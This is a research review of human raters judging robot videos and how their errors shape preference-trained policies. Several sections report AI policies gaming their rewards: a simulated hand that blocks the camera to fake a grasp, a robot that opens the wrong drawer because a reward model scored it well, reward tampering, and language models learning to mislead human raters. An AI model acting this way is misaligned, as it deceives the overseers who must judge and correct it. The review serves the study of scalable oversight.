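*RobotArena ∞* recruited workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The workers watched two simulated robots side by side, described what each had done, and then chose the better one or declared a tie. The team considers using ordinary people an advantage, since robots are ultimately meant to serve them.

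To qualify, a worker had to judge at least 8 of 10 video pairs correctly, and the researchers had chosen pairs with clear differences. Someone who picked a side at random would pass about 5% of the time, so the quiz excludes most people who don't watch the videos. It is less effective against people who watch carelessly. A worker who gets 80% of these easy pairs right would pass 68% of the time, and one who gets 70% right would pass 38%. Because the pairs were easy, passing is also weak evidence that a worker can judge close ones.

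The team reports that requiring a written justification made the annotations more accurate. This is plausible because workers have to watch both videos to describe them, and anyone looking for quick money may give up. However, the team gives no figures for the improvement and doesn't explain how it measured accuracy. Having to write a reason could also bias people toward qualities that are easy to put into words, such as whether the robot completed the task, and away from slight differences in how it moved.

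The paper doesn't report how often workers agreed with each other, but it may well be possible to calculate this from the data. With six policies and 70 simulated scenes, each pair of policies would have received about eight verdicts per scene if the comparisons were spread evenly. The published ranking's confidence intervals show how precisely the team estimated the workers' overall preferences, not how often two workers agreed about the same videos. The team also left out ties when fitting the Bradley-Terry model, so the ranking doesn't show how often workers saw no difference.

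The workers and Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked the six policies in the same order. Two random rankings of six policies would match only once in 720 times. The rankings matched even though the model's prompt included the positions of the objects and a record of contacts from the simulator, which the workers didn't have, in addition to the video frames.

But the AI model scored only progress toward the goal, so the match shows that the workers could tell which policies got further, not that they noticed rough contact. Its scores were also sometimes wrong. The team describes a policy called Octo that scored well in one group of scenes because it slowly lowered its arm and the target happened to be in the way.

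### Questions that divide trained annotators

Annotators agree more closely when they answer specific questions with written rules. For Zhang and colleagues, three annotators reviewed each attempt independently, using the images that the AI model had seen, its commands to the robot and the final result. They answered nine yes-or-no questions, with examples of what counted as a yes:

| What the annotators had to judge | All three agreed | Kappa |
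|---|---|---|
| Analyzed fine details before touching the object | 87.4% | 0.80 |
| Looked for missing visual information and used it | 92.8% | 0.90 |
| Understood where the gripper was relative to the object | 94.7% | 0.89 |
| Noticed an error after making it | 96.4% | 0.95 |
| Changed its approach after a failure | 96.8% | 0.95 |
| Planned a sensible sequence of actions | 97.1% | 0.96 |
| Found the right object | 97.4% | 0.72 |
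| Corrected a deviation before it caused a failure | 99.4% | 0.98 |
| Used the controls in a meaningful way | 99.9% | 0.97 |

Across all nine questions, the annotators were unanimous on 95.7% of labels, and kappa was 0.94. Kappa was low for the question about finding the right object, mainly because the answer was yes in 97% of attempts, which makes chance agreement high.

The question about fine details produced a third of all the split votes. It asked annotators whether the model had accounted for details such as fingertip placement, gripper angle and approach height. Under the rules, they could answer yes even if the grasp then failed. They were therefore judging how carefully the robot positioned its gripper before contact, which is harder to see than whether it found the right object.

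These splits were frequent enough to change which model ranked first at analyzing fine details. By majority vote, Anthropic's Opus-5 did so in 77.9% of attempts, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol at 74.6%. When the team counted only unanimous votes, GPT-5.6-sol led with 62.5%. The three strongest models overall were the same under both rules.

Overall agreement was probably high because these annotators had more information and narrower questions than Wang and colleagues' annotators, not because they were better. Many of the attempts were also easy to classify, since eight of the 12 AI models completed at most 15% of the tasks. A wide range of skill makes raters look more reliable, as with Dean and colleagues' eye surgeons.

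The agreement figures cover the annotators' answers, but they also leave out the initial vote on whether there had been a visible error. Three questions, about noticing and correcting errors, were asked only if the majority voted that there had been one. For anyone who wants to use people as overseers, agreement on whether something went wrong may be the most important figure.

*RoboGaze* reports a kappa of 0.74 between two trained annotators who independently labeled whether each clip contained a failure. About 77% of the clips did. If both annotators reported failures at roughly that rate, they agreed on about 91% of clips.

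They agreed less about what the failure was. Three senior annotators labeled 180 clips, and their lists of failures matched with a score of 74.6 out of 100. The score falls when one annotator reports a failure that another doesn't, or when two describe the same failure differently. An AI model judged how similar the descriptions were, so the score is approximate. For failures that two annotators both reported, the time spans overlapped by 0.69 on average. Two one-second spans that start about 0.18 seconds apart overlap by that much, which is close agreement for such brief events.

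The annotators disagreed most about visual quality and physical plausibility, which covers problems such as a hand passing through a cup or an object moving without support. AI systems also did worse relative to people on the kinds of failure that people disagreed about most. The researchers suggest that ordinary video frames may not contain enough information to settle some of these cases.

Contact was therefore a likely source of disagreement in both studies, although people judged how careful the robot was before touching an object in one and whether the physics looked right in the other.

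### Whether annotators copy the outcome

An annotator who sees the robot succeed might answer yes to everything. Zhang and colleagues checked for this in 1,680 attempts that had a matching success record from the simulator. If annotators had copied the outcome, their labels would have agreed with that record almost perfectly.

The annotators' labels did not always match the outcome of an attempt. In more than 1,100 failed attempts, the annotators said that the model had found the right object. For the question about fine details, the labels matched the outcome 82% of the time. The annotators answered no in 116 successful attempts and yes in 185 failed ones.

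This rules out pure copying but not a weaker influence. The paper's figures imply that about 500 of the 1,680 attempts succeeded. The annotators must therefore have credited the model with careful analysis in about 76% of the successes and 16% of the failures. Careful analysis should make success more likely, which would explain some of the gap. But the annotators could see how each attempt ended, and a halo effect would widen the gap. To separate these two effects, researchers could stop the recording just before contact for some annotators and show the whole attempt to others.

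The outcome could also have affected how annotators saw the movements in Wang and colleagues' success-failure pairs. The team asked for only one overall choice, so the data can't show whether it did.

### Accuracy against what the video leaves out

These studies provide much more evidence about agreement than about accuracy. Wang and colleagues knew which attempt had succeeded in 67 pairs of each set, but they report how often the annotators agreed with one another, not how often the annotators chose the successful attempt. That figure would have been a limited measure of accuracy, because viewers can usually see for themselves whether an attempt succeeded.

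None of the five studies planted a known fault in a recording or compared people's individual verdicts with measurements of force or contact. Such a comparison is impossible for AI-generated clips, because there was no robot and so no force to measure. Simulators do calculate contact, and some of the success tests in Zhang and colleagues' study depend on it, so the researchers could have checked the annotators' labels against those records. But simulated contact is only an approximation, and *RobotArena ∞* says that current simulators still have trouble with fine contact, such as plugging in a charger. The most convincing test would therefore use a real robot with force sensors.

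The possible error depends on how often hidden information would change the right answer. Suppose the consensus among viewers is correct for 80% of pairs, but in the other 20% the better attempt is the one that used less force, which viewers can't see. If the visible differences in those pairs are unrelated to force, an annotator like Wang and colleagues' would be right about 84% of the time overall, and a majority of three about 89%. If the rougher attempt also looks steadier, as in the example of the tightly gripped cup, those figures fall to 76% and 79%, and adding more annotators would not raise the majority's accuracy above 80%. In both cases, the three annotators would still be unanimous on 80% of pairs.

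## How errors in human comparisons pass into a trained robot

When engineers train a robot's policy on people's comparisons, wrong answers can change what the robot does. If they use the comparisons only to rank policies, a wrong answer can at worst misplace a policy in the ranking.

### From comparisons to behavior

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots in a repeating cycle:

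1. The policy controls the robot, and a program cuts the recordings into clips of one to two seconds.
2. A person watches two clips and picks the better one, calls them equal, or says they can't be compared.
3. A reward model learns to assign a number to every moment, so that the clips people prefer tend to have higher totals.
4. The policy changes in ways that raise its predicted reward, and the person gets new clips to compare.

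The reward model uses the Bradley-Terry formula, with each clip's total predicted reward as that clip's strength. People never say which moment made a clip better, so the model has to infer this from many comparisons.

The person comparing clips sees very little of the robot's training. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), teaching a simulated robot to do a backflip took about 900 comparisons, while the policy accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience. The clips add up to an hour at most, so the reward model alone scored nearly everything the robot did.

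It is important to keep collecting comparisons as the behavior changes, because training can otherwise go wrong even without human error. In one test, Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training, using error-free answers generated from the true score. A policy playing the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to endless rallies.

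On most of the simulated robot tasks, people's answers ranged from half as useful as error-free answers to equally useful. The standard versions of these tasks penalize large torques (turning forces at the joints), but the team removed that penalty because viewers can't see torque directly. The results therefore don't show whether people can teach a robot to limit its force by judging videos.

### The false grasp

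The same project produced the best-known case of a robot learning from a viewer's mistake. A simulated hand being trained to grasp an object learned to place itself between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp on video. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), which retells surprising results from AI research, attributes this to the evaluators having only one view of the scene.

The policy could have learned to appear to grasp the object without any information about the people watching. In some early clips, the hand probably lined up with the object by chance. If people mistook these clips for grasps and preferred them, the reward model would have learned to score them highly, and training would have made the behavior more common. Lining up the hand with an object is also easier than controlling the fingers well enough to hold it.

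The researchers added thick white lines to the scene to help evaluators judge depth. OpenAI reports that this solved the problem, but gives no figures for how often evaluators mistook a false grasp for a real one, before or after the change. The lines helped only with depth and would not show how hard a hand was squeezing.

### Random errors and shared errors

Suppose people would prefer clip A to clip B in a share p of comparisons, but 10% of their answers are flipped at random. The share of answers that favor A is then

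0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.1 + 0.8p

If p is 60%, the observed share is 58%. A is still ahead, but its lead over an even split has shrunk from 10 points to 8, a factor of 0.8. The number of comparisons needed to detect a small lead grows with the inverse square of the lead, so the team needs about 1.6 times as many (1/0.8²).

| Answers flipped at random | Remaining lead | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|
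| 5% | 90% | 1.2 times as many |
| 10% | 80% | 1.6 times as many |
| 20% | 60% | 2.8 times as many |
| 40% | 20% | 25 times as many |
| 50% | None | No number is enough |

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a correction for randomly flipped labels in language model training that relies on the same shrinkage. It puts most real error rates between 5% and 20%. Wang and colleagues' annotators each disagreed with the consensus about 7% of the time. If those disagreements were all random, they would raise the number of comparisons needed by only about a third.

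Errors that viewers share have a very different effect from random errors. Suppose a fake grasp looks convincing enough that viewers prefer it to a real one in 60% of comparisons. The table compares this with the earlier case, in which 60% would prefer the real grasp but 10% of answers are flipped at random.

| Number of comparisons | Chance that most answers favor the fake: random flips | Chance that most answers favor the fake: convincing fake |
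|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 60% |
| 25 | 21% | 85% |
| 101 | 5% | 98% |
| 1,001 | Almost zero | Almost 100% |

More data corrects the random errors but makes the wrong preference more certain.

Training can also turn a slight preference into one-sided behavior. If people choose the fake grasp over the real one in 60% of comparisons, the Bradley-Terry model gives the fake grasp a reward only 0.4 higher. But if a policy can do both equally well and training only maximizes reward, the best policy will fake the grasp every time.

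### Errors that depend on what the clips show

Robotics researchers often test their methods with simulated raters whose errors are partly or wholly random. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) flips 10% or 20% of answers and simulates short-sighted raters and skipped questions. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) also flips answers, independently and at random.

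Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, compared random errors with errors concentrated in particular kinds of pairs. They generated answers from the true score, made 10% to 40% of them wrong, and trained three simulated bodies to walk or run. The table shows the average final scores for a two-legged runner:

| Which answers were wrong | 10% wrong | 20% wrong | 30% wrong | 40% wrong |
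|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ones | 652 | 555 | 473 | 309 |
| Those about clips with similar movements | 585 | 568 | 381 | 270 |
| Those about clips with nearly equal predicted rewards | 550 | 455 | 182 | 2 |

When 40% of answers were wrong, the runner still learned something if the errors were random, but almost nothing if they fell on pairs with nearly equal predicted rewards. The smaller differences could easily be chance, because each average comes from only five runs. The pattern also differed for a simulated walker, where errors about similar movements did less damage than random errors at the same error rate (360 against 120).

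Choosing the wrong clip may do little harm when the two are almost equally good. Li and colleagues also used a small vision-language model as the rater for a simple task, balancing a pole on a cart. The model chose the wrong clip 46% of the time, but mostly when the images were similar, and the policy still learned the task. With the same share of random errors, the policy failed. In a harder task, a robot arm had to move a ball into a goal that sometimes hid most of the ball. Three such models were wrong 30% to 46% of the time, and none of the policies learned the task.

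The training method in the table tries to remove wrong answers by filtering out those that conflict with the reward model's predictions. Li and colleagues found that it often did worse than methods with no filter. Such a filter does little to catch an error that raters share, because a reward model that has learned the error will predict the same wrong answers.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

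*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) presents a theory of training with raters who see only part of an attempt. In the theory, a rater forms a belief about what happened and prefers the attempt with the higher expected value under that belief. The training method wrongly assumes that the rater saw everything, so it rewards the policy for how good its attempts look to the rater.

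Rater errors can cause two kinds of failure, neither of which requires any intent to deceive. In deceptive inflation, the policy looks better than the policy that is actually best because raters overestimate it more. In overjustification, the policy loses some true value by behaving in ways that make raters underestimate it less.

Suppose a robot sets cups on a plate, and all that matters is whether each cup stays whole. The robot can place a cup in full view, where the viewer sees whether it chips, or with its hand blocking the camera.

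| Viewer | Placement | Cups that stay whole | Share the viewer believes stay whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | In view | 70% | 70% |
| Trusting | Hidden | 50% | 90% |
| Skeptical | In view | 70% | 70% |
| Skeptical | Hidden | 90% | 60% |

With the trusting viewer, training favors the hidden placement because it looks better (90% against 70%), even though it chips more cups, which is called deceptive inflation. The skeptical viewer's robot has a better grip that keeps 90% of cups whole but happens to block the camera. Because this viewer doubts what they can't see, training favors the visible placement and more cups chip, which is called overjustification.

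Lang and colleagues prove that at least one of these failures must occur if the policy that looks best is not truly best and the truly best policy doesn't look best. The proof assumes that comparisons are unlimited, that the same events always look the same to the rater, and that raters' answers follow the Bradley-Terry model, given their beliefs. The researchers acknowledge that real people don't answer this way, but expect problems in practice to be at least as bad.

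Knowing more about how the policy behaves can help. If the trusting viewer knew that the hidden placement chips half the cups, they would judge the placement correctly without seeing the cups. Lang and colleagues show that a rater who knew exactly how the policy behaves and reasoned perfectly would cause no such error on average.

Another approach is to correct for the rater's beliefs during training. In four simulated tests of installing software, the ordinary method never found the best behavior, while a method given the rater's beliefs found it in three. The researchers attribute one of those three successes to luck, because the rater's answers fit more than one set of values.

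In the cup example, when the robot's hand blocks the view, the viewer gives the same answer whether the cup is chipped or whole, so engineers can't tell from that answer how much the viewer values each hidden outcome. They can avoid this problem if they can assume that a chipped cup is equally bad whether or not anyone sees it, because they can then learn its value from attempts in full view.

Lang and Forré (2025) develop a more general version of this idea in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*. They describe each attempt in terms of features that people care about, and attribute a viewer's answer to the features the viewer believed were present. If a viewer approved of the false grasp because they thought the hand was holding the object, the approval would count in favor of holding the object. This requires a good model of what viewers believe, which Lang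 and Forré suggest building from large AI models. Their paper is theoretical, so it doesn't show how well the method would work with real viewers.

### A mistake can spread without scoring highest

A fake grasp can become more common even if it looks no better than a real one. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this kind of problem with a simulated robot that had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. Before the experiment, the robot opened the correct drawer in 17.2% of attempts and opened the drawer above it instead in another 14.1%.

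The team trained the policy with Robometer, an existing reward model that scores images of an attempt. Successes scored 0.64 on average, and wrong-drawer attempts scored 0.61. The average for all attempts was 0.32, so the remaining failures must have averaged about 0.18.

In the team's model of training, each kind of attempt changes in frequency according to

new share ∝ old share × e^(reward/β)

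where a smaller β means stronger training. When training is weak, anything that scores above average becomes more common. Both successes and wrong-drawer attempts scored far above average, and both increased, by 10.2 and 10.9 percentage points. When the team instead rewarded true task completion, as recorded by the simulator, successes rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer attempts by only 1.6, which could be chance.

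The team then ran the policies on a real robot arm, with 120 trials for each row of this table:

| Reward used in training | Opened the correct drawer | Failed and opened the wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| True task completion | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Robometer, with the other drawers reset in the images | 18.3% | 10.8% |

The wrong-drawer rate was 14.2 points higher with Robometer than with true task completion (95% confidence interval roughly 4 to 25 points). For the last row, the team re-rendered the simulated images with the other drawers in their starting positions, so that moving them earned no reward. The improvement is good evidence that Robometer's reward for moving the wrong drawer caused the problem.

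Someone who checked only the success rate would have thought training with Robometer had worked. Robometer's overall accuracy also looked good. Given a randomly chosen success and failure, it scored the success higher 85% of the time, but only 54% when the failure was a wrong-drawer attempt. Human raters' average accuracy could hide a similar weakness if most of the failures they see are obvious.

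Luo and colleagues also predicted when the problem would occur in a second task, stacking a cube on a block. They expected training with Robometer to make the robot stack the wrong cube more often in one of three setups. Wrong-cube stacks rose from 20% to 69% of attempts in that setup and disappeared in the other two.

These were errors by reward models, and people would probably notice that a robot had opened the wrong drawer. But training responds to the reward, whatever caused the error in it. If people rated false grasps much higher than clumsy misses, training could make false grasps more common in the same way.

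### Why figures from surgery and sport may be optimistic

Training a robot can make a rater less accurate even if the rater's judgment doesn't change. Suppose 1% of the robot's attempts are real grasps, 1% are convincing fakes and 98% are obvious failures. A rater who accepts every fake but judges the other attempts correctly is right 99% of the time. If training then replaces all the obvious failures with equal numbers of real grasps and fakes, the same rater will be right only 50% of the time.

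Most surgeons in the rating studies had not trained to exploit the raters' mistakes, so those studies are more like the situation before a robot is trained. In *CriticHack*, by contrast, the reward model scored 5,040 attempts in a single training run.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) provides evidence from outside robotics. Training language models on an imperfect reward made people more likely to approve wrong answers. This effect was much smaller when the researchers rewarded only truly correct answers and programs.

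Gymnasts also spend years learning what the rules reward, so the judging errors in competition records already reflect some adaptation to the judges. That makes judged sports a closer parallel to trained robots than surgery is. But a policy is scored in training far more often than a gymnast performs for judges. A gymnast also can't easily hide a fall from a whole panel, while a robot filmed by a single camera may only have to hide its mistake from one angle.

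The results from *CriticHack* are strong evidence against relying on a robot's weakness to keep it from exploiting raters during training. Atreya and colleagues suggested in 2025, about their own rankings, that robots were still too weak to exploit raters much. In *CriticHack*, the real robot arm opened the correct drawer in only about one attempt in nine before training, yet its wrong-drawer rate nearly tripled afterward. Weakness may make the problem worse, because a weak policy produces many low-scoring failures that training can replace with convincing mistakes. The simulated hand in 2017 was also weak, and a false grasp was easier for it than a real one.

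Still, a policy has to come across a mistake in the reward before training can reinforce it. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) tested this with simulated robots and deliberately flawed rewards. In one task, a robot could tamper with its reward by reaching a region it was very unlikely to reach through random movements. With a standard training method, the robot consistently learned to do this once its target happened to fall inside that region.

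## What improves human judgment of recordings

Averaging over more raters reduces only the errors they don't share. To reduce shared errors, a team has to change what the raters know or can see. Researchers have trained raters, given them clearer scales, added data missing from the video, and handed part of the judging to machines. Most of their studies tested whether raters agreed more, and only a few tested whether they were more accurate.

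### Training raters

In *RoboJudge*, Ma, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained 20 annotators to score AI-generated videos of robots and human hands manipulating objects. Annotators gave each video a score from 1 to 5 for physical realism and another for how well it followed an instruction. They practiced in four rounds of 100 videos, and reviewers gave them feedback on their disagreements.

| How closely two annotators' scores matched | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
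|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same score | 32.8% | 39.0% | 38.3% | 52.9% |
| Within one point | 76.2% | 78.1% | 81.2% | 92.1% |
| Average difference in points | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.58 |

Two people choosing scores at random would match 20% of the time. Using that rate as chance agreement gives a rise in kappa from about 0.16 to 0.41. This is a clear improvement, but the study had no untrained comparison group, and easier videos in the last round could explain part of the gain.

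Higher agreement also doesn't show that the annotators became more accurate. Feedback can correct a misunderstanding of the scale, but it can also teach everyone the reviewers' own mistakes. Suppose each annotator's error is typically 1 point before training and independent of the others' errors, and that training halves this individual error but adds a shared error of 0.5 points. The training would help a team that uses one annotator per video, because the typical error would fall from 1 point to 0.71. It would harm a team that averages ten annotators' ratings, because the error in the average would rise from 0.32 to 0.52.

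Surgical raters often train by agreeing on a standard. For *Error-based assessment of technical performance in pediatric laparoscopic inguinal hernia repair*, two raters watched five videos together and discussed what counted as an error. One already knew the rating method well, so the other may have adopted that rater's views.

Randomized trials provide better evidence about the effect of training. In *The effect of rater training on the reliability and validity*, Maniar randomly assigned 47 surgeons to receive training or none before they rated ten recordings of trainees stitching and tying knots. The training was a seven-minute video that defined the terms on the rating forms and described the performance that deserved each score.

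| Form | ICC for one rater, trained | ICC for one rater, untrained |
|---|---|---|
| A mark on a line from "unable" to "safe and independent" | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| A version of the OSATS global scale | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Checklist | 0.46 | 0.33 |

None of these differences was statistically significant, but the trial was too small to rule out a useful effect. If the difference in the first row is real, training would cut the number of raters needed for a reliability of 0.90 from 11 to 4. Each surgeon would have had to rate about 60 performances for the trial to detect an effect reliably.

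Maniar also measured agreement after a delay, but the initial effect of training was uncertain, so the trial can't show how quickly any benefit wears off.

The review *Rater Training in Medical Education* describes a trial that came closer to testing accuracy. It randomly assigned 44 surgeons to a longer or shorter version of this kind of training and compared their scores with an expert consensus. Accuracy was 88% after the longer version and 80% after the shorter one, but the difference was not significant. Since all the surgeons received some training, the trial can't show whether training is better than none. If the experts were wrong, training surgeons to match them would also make the surgeons wrong.

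The content of the training may also matter. In another study in the review, surgeons who watched a video about common rating errors were no more reliable than untrained surgeons (0.71 against 0.80), though only eight surgeons took part.

### Scales with example clips

A rating scale can include examples of what its scores mean. Patnaik and colleagues tested a suturing scale that had example clips for eight aspects of technique, with captions to help people who had never performed surgery. The 11 raters received no other training.

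| Raters | ICC without clips, earlier study | ICC with clips | Correlation with objective score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices (four students) | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Intermediates (four, including residents and research fellows) | Not tested | 0.96 | 0.81 |
| Experts (three attending surgeons) | 0.69 | 0.94 | 0.84 |

If the clips caused the improvement over the earlier study, they helped the surgeons more than the students. Perhaps the surgeons already knew what to look for and only needed to agree on how good a performance had to be for each score.

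The researchers conclude that less experienced raters were about as consistent as experts, but the students' figures don't support this well. If the ICCs describe each group's average score, a single student's reliability was about 0.57, compared with 0.84 for a single surgeon. The students were also less accurate. If scores follow a bell curve, the correlations imply that surgeons would rank about 82% of pairs of performances correctly, and students about 74%.

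Even that accuracy depends heavily on judging speed. The objective score starts at 600 points and drops by one for each second taken, ten for each millimeter by which the stitch misses its mark, and 100 if the knot partly slips. A partly slipping knot therefore lowers the score by the same amount as 100 extra seconds, so a rater who just preferred fast surgeons could do quite well.

Robotics teams could use clips to show annotators what they mean by "smooth" or "hesitant". Clips would be less useful for teaching annotators to judge grip force, because a safe grip and a dangerous one can look identical.

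Teams can also withhold information that might bias a score. Ma and colleagues' annotators judged physical realism without seeing the instruction, so they couldn't mark a video down for showing the wrong task. This should reduce the halo effect.

### Showing viewers what the video leaves out

A second camera can help viewers judge depth. In the earlier example, moving a cup 2 centimeters away from the camera barely changed its image. A camera at the same distance but off to the side would show the same movement as a shift of about 20 pixels, so a gripper that stopped short of the cup would be much easier to notice. The second camera might also show contact that the robot's hand hides from the first. But viewers can't watch both videos closely at once, and might miss a brief slip in one while looking at the other.

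Ordinary cameras can't show how hard a rigid gripper squeezes a rigid cup, no matter how many are used, so measuring that takes a force sensor. *RoboFailAtlas* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) includes this limit in its rules for labeling robot failures. One of its 36 failure types is exceeding a physical limit, and that label requires a reliable measurement as evidence. When the evidence for a label is insufficient, the rules call for "unknown", and the team leaves that label out of training.

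Once a sensor has measured the grip force, a program can compare two attempts without a human viewer. People still have to decide how much a gentler grip matters if the robot also takes twice as long.

Data on a robot's own movements can be surprisingly informative, at least to programs that predict whether the robot will fail. *EgoOddball* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) includes a test of such programs on 1,248 attempts at two tasks. The test measured how often a program gave a failed attempt a higher risk score than a successful one. Adding video to data on the robot's state and actions raised this figure by only 0.35 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.62).

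This doesn't mean people would learn as much from a graph of joint positions. A policy's actions also depend on what its cameras see, so the action data contain some visual information.

The same researchers found that the length of a recording can reveal the outcome. If recordings stop when the robot succeeds, failed attempts tend to last longer. A program that used only elapsed time matched or beat an existing failure detector on four of five tasks. On one pushing task, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on failures and on successes) was 97%, compared with 71% for the detector. The program's advantage disappeared when the score gave credit for early warnings.

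Viewers can sometimes also guess the outcome from a video's length. A team testing whether force data or a second camera helps viewers should therefore use clips whose length doesn't reveal the outcome.

### Machines that measure movement

Gymnastics has a system that gives judges measurements they can't make by eye. The international gymnastics federation and the technology company Fujitsu started working on it in 2017, and the federation first used it at the 2019 World Championships. *Computerised Gymnastics Judging Scoring System Implementation*, by Allen, Fenton and Parry, describes how 3D sensors record the gymnast and a program compares the movement with the federation's standards. Judges can view the movement in three dimensions and measure its angles.

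Measuring arm angles in three dimensions could correct the errors that Plessner and Schallies found when judges assessed those angles from photographs, because the measurement doesn't depend on where a judge sits. It also comes from outside the panel, so it could expose an error that every judge makes. The federation's older program for monitoring judges can't expose such an error when it compares judges only with the panel's median.

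Allen and colleagues interviewed nine people, including judges, coaches and gymnasts. Most thought the system could not judge artistry. Some also worried about its accuracy and about which version of a skill it would treat as correct. The interviews show what people expected of the system, but not whether it improved the scores.

### Machines that learn from human ratings

Programs that score surgical videos usually learn from human judgments. *Technical skill assessment in minimally invasive surgery using artificial intelligence* (Pedrett, Mascagni and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 50 studies of programs that assess surgeons' skill from video, instrument movements or other data. Reported accuracy ranged from 58% in one study to 100% in others. For programs that predict scores on standard forms such as OSATS and GEARS, it ranged from 63% to 100%.

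The high figures are weaker evidence than they seem. Every program was still in development. Only four studies had tested theirs on outside data, and only 11 used real operations. Twenty-one used the same collection of recordings, in which eight surgeons perform three simulated tasks, and three of the perfect scores came from it. With so few surgeons, a program may learn to recognize individuals. If it was trained on some of a surgeon's recordings, it can then rate the others correctly from that surgeon's habits, without recognizing skill.

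A program trained on ratings also learns the raters' shared errors. A program that perfectly predicted a panel's average score would save surgeons a lot of time and always give the same video the same score, but it would be no more accurate than the panel.

### AI models as judges of robot videos

Ma and colleagues tested 29 existing AI judges on 800 generated videos and then trained their own, RoboJudge-9B. For each video, one annotator gave scores, a second reviewed them and an expert made the final decision. The table compares three of the AI judges with these final scores:

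| AI judge | Correlation, physical realism | Correlation, following the instruction | Correlation, overall | Same score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.489 | 0.733 | 0.618 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.611 | 0.709 | 0.630 | 29.3% |
| RoboJudge-9B | 0.645 | 0.775 | 0.719 | 47.3% |

RoboJudge-9B matched the final score almost as often as the annotators had matched one another in their last practice round (52.9%), though on different videos. Gemini had the highest correlation of the existing models but rarely gave exactly the same score, probably because it was consistently too strict or too lenient. It could still be useful for ranking videos. In one simulator, Wang and colleagues' model judges chose between two attempts about as well as another annotator did.

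An attentive person would probably catch some of the models' mistakes. GPT-5.5 missed extra hands in one video, and another model credited a robot with completing a task although the refrigerator door had stayed closed. Giving GPT-5.5 more frames did not help. Its overall correlation was about 0.62 whether it saw two, four or eight frames per second, which suggests that its main difficulty was interpreting the images.

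RoboJudge-9B was trained on more than 12,000 scored videos. Three AI models proposed scores, and human annotators corrected the averages. RoboJudge-9B outperformed all three models, so the corrections probably helped, although averaging may have helped too. But annotators who start from a proposed score may accept a mistake that they would not have made themselves.

Zhao and colleagues' study raises the same concern. They used Gemini to draft labels for 29,500 simulated robot attempts, then checked the drafts with software, another round of AI review and people. To measure quality, two annotators independently reviewed a sample, and a third settled their differences. The two annotators agreed 92.5% of the time, while Gemini's lists of faults overlapped with the final human lists by an average of 82.2%. For example, if both lists contain the same two faults and one also contains a third, the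 overlap is two-thirds.

Zhao and colleagues do not say whether the two annotators saw Gemini's labels first. If they did, their agreement could be misleadingly high. Suppose Gemini's labels were wrong on 20% of items and each annotator independently corrected a quarter of the errors. The annotators would agree on 92.5% of items, although each would be right on only 85%. Gemini's agreement with the final labels was not close to 100%, so the real annotators did not simply approve its labels.

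The team also tested whether the labels were useful for training. On five simulated tasks, policies succeeded in 50.6% of attempts when their reward model was trained on both task progress and the failure labels, compared with 40.0% when it was trained on task progress alone. Because the simulator determined success, this result doesn't depend on the annotators' opinions and is good evidence that the labels, despite their errors, contained real information about the robot's behavior.

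For scalable oversight, an AI assistant is most useful if it detects faults the viewer would miss. Suppose a viewer and an assistant each detect 60% of faults. If their misses are independent, together they will detect 84%. The 3D sensors in gymnastics are closer to this case. If the assistant has learned to copy the viewer and misses the same faults, they will still detect only 60%, and a program trained on the viewer's own ratings is closer to this case.

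None of these movement studies tested whether people judged recordings more accurately with an AI assistant. The viewer in this example looks just as carefully with the assistant as without it, but real viewers may become less careful.

### Passing checks, confidence and planted faults

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) shows how a reassuring signal can mislead people overseeing an AI coding agent. In the study, 36 people completed six short programming tasks with the agent. Its code was correct in two tasks, failed an automatic check in two, and passed the check but contained a silent defect in the other two. The researchers had told participants that the check covered only basic functions.

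Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects. After 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect.

Most participants looked beyond the automatic check, but their extra checks often did not reveal the defect. In one task, the code was supposed to subtract refunds from a customer's bill but ignored them. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. Across all the silent-defect tasks, participants took some extra step to check the code in 65 of 71 cases but produced evidence of the defect in only 35. In five of those 35, they did not recognize what the evidence meant.

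An overseer reviewing a recording of a robot handling a cup might stop looking for problems after seeing an automatic "task completed" message, even though the message doesn't include how hard the robot gripped the cup. Showing force readings beside the video would help only if the overseer knew which readings were dangerous.

A visible failure may make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task with a failed check, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from six people, so it is weak evidence of how quickly the extra care fades.

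Telling people what they missed may have a larger effect. After the first round of three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had done. They had fixed 28% of silent defects in that round, and fixed 51% in the next. They were no more likely to make extra checks, but more of those checks revealed the defect. Their confidence hardly changed. Every participant received the feedback, so practice could explain some of the improvement.

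Dissanayake and colleagues could measure these misses only because they had planted the defects. A robotics team could do something similar by mixing in recordings with faults that a force sensor had detected. These should include pairs in which the rougher attempt looks better, since a test made up of obvious cases is a poor measure of what a rater misses. With 50 planted faults, a rater who caught 40% would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

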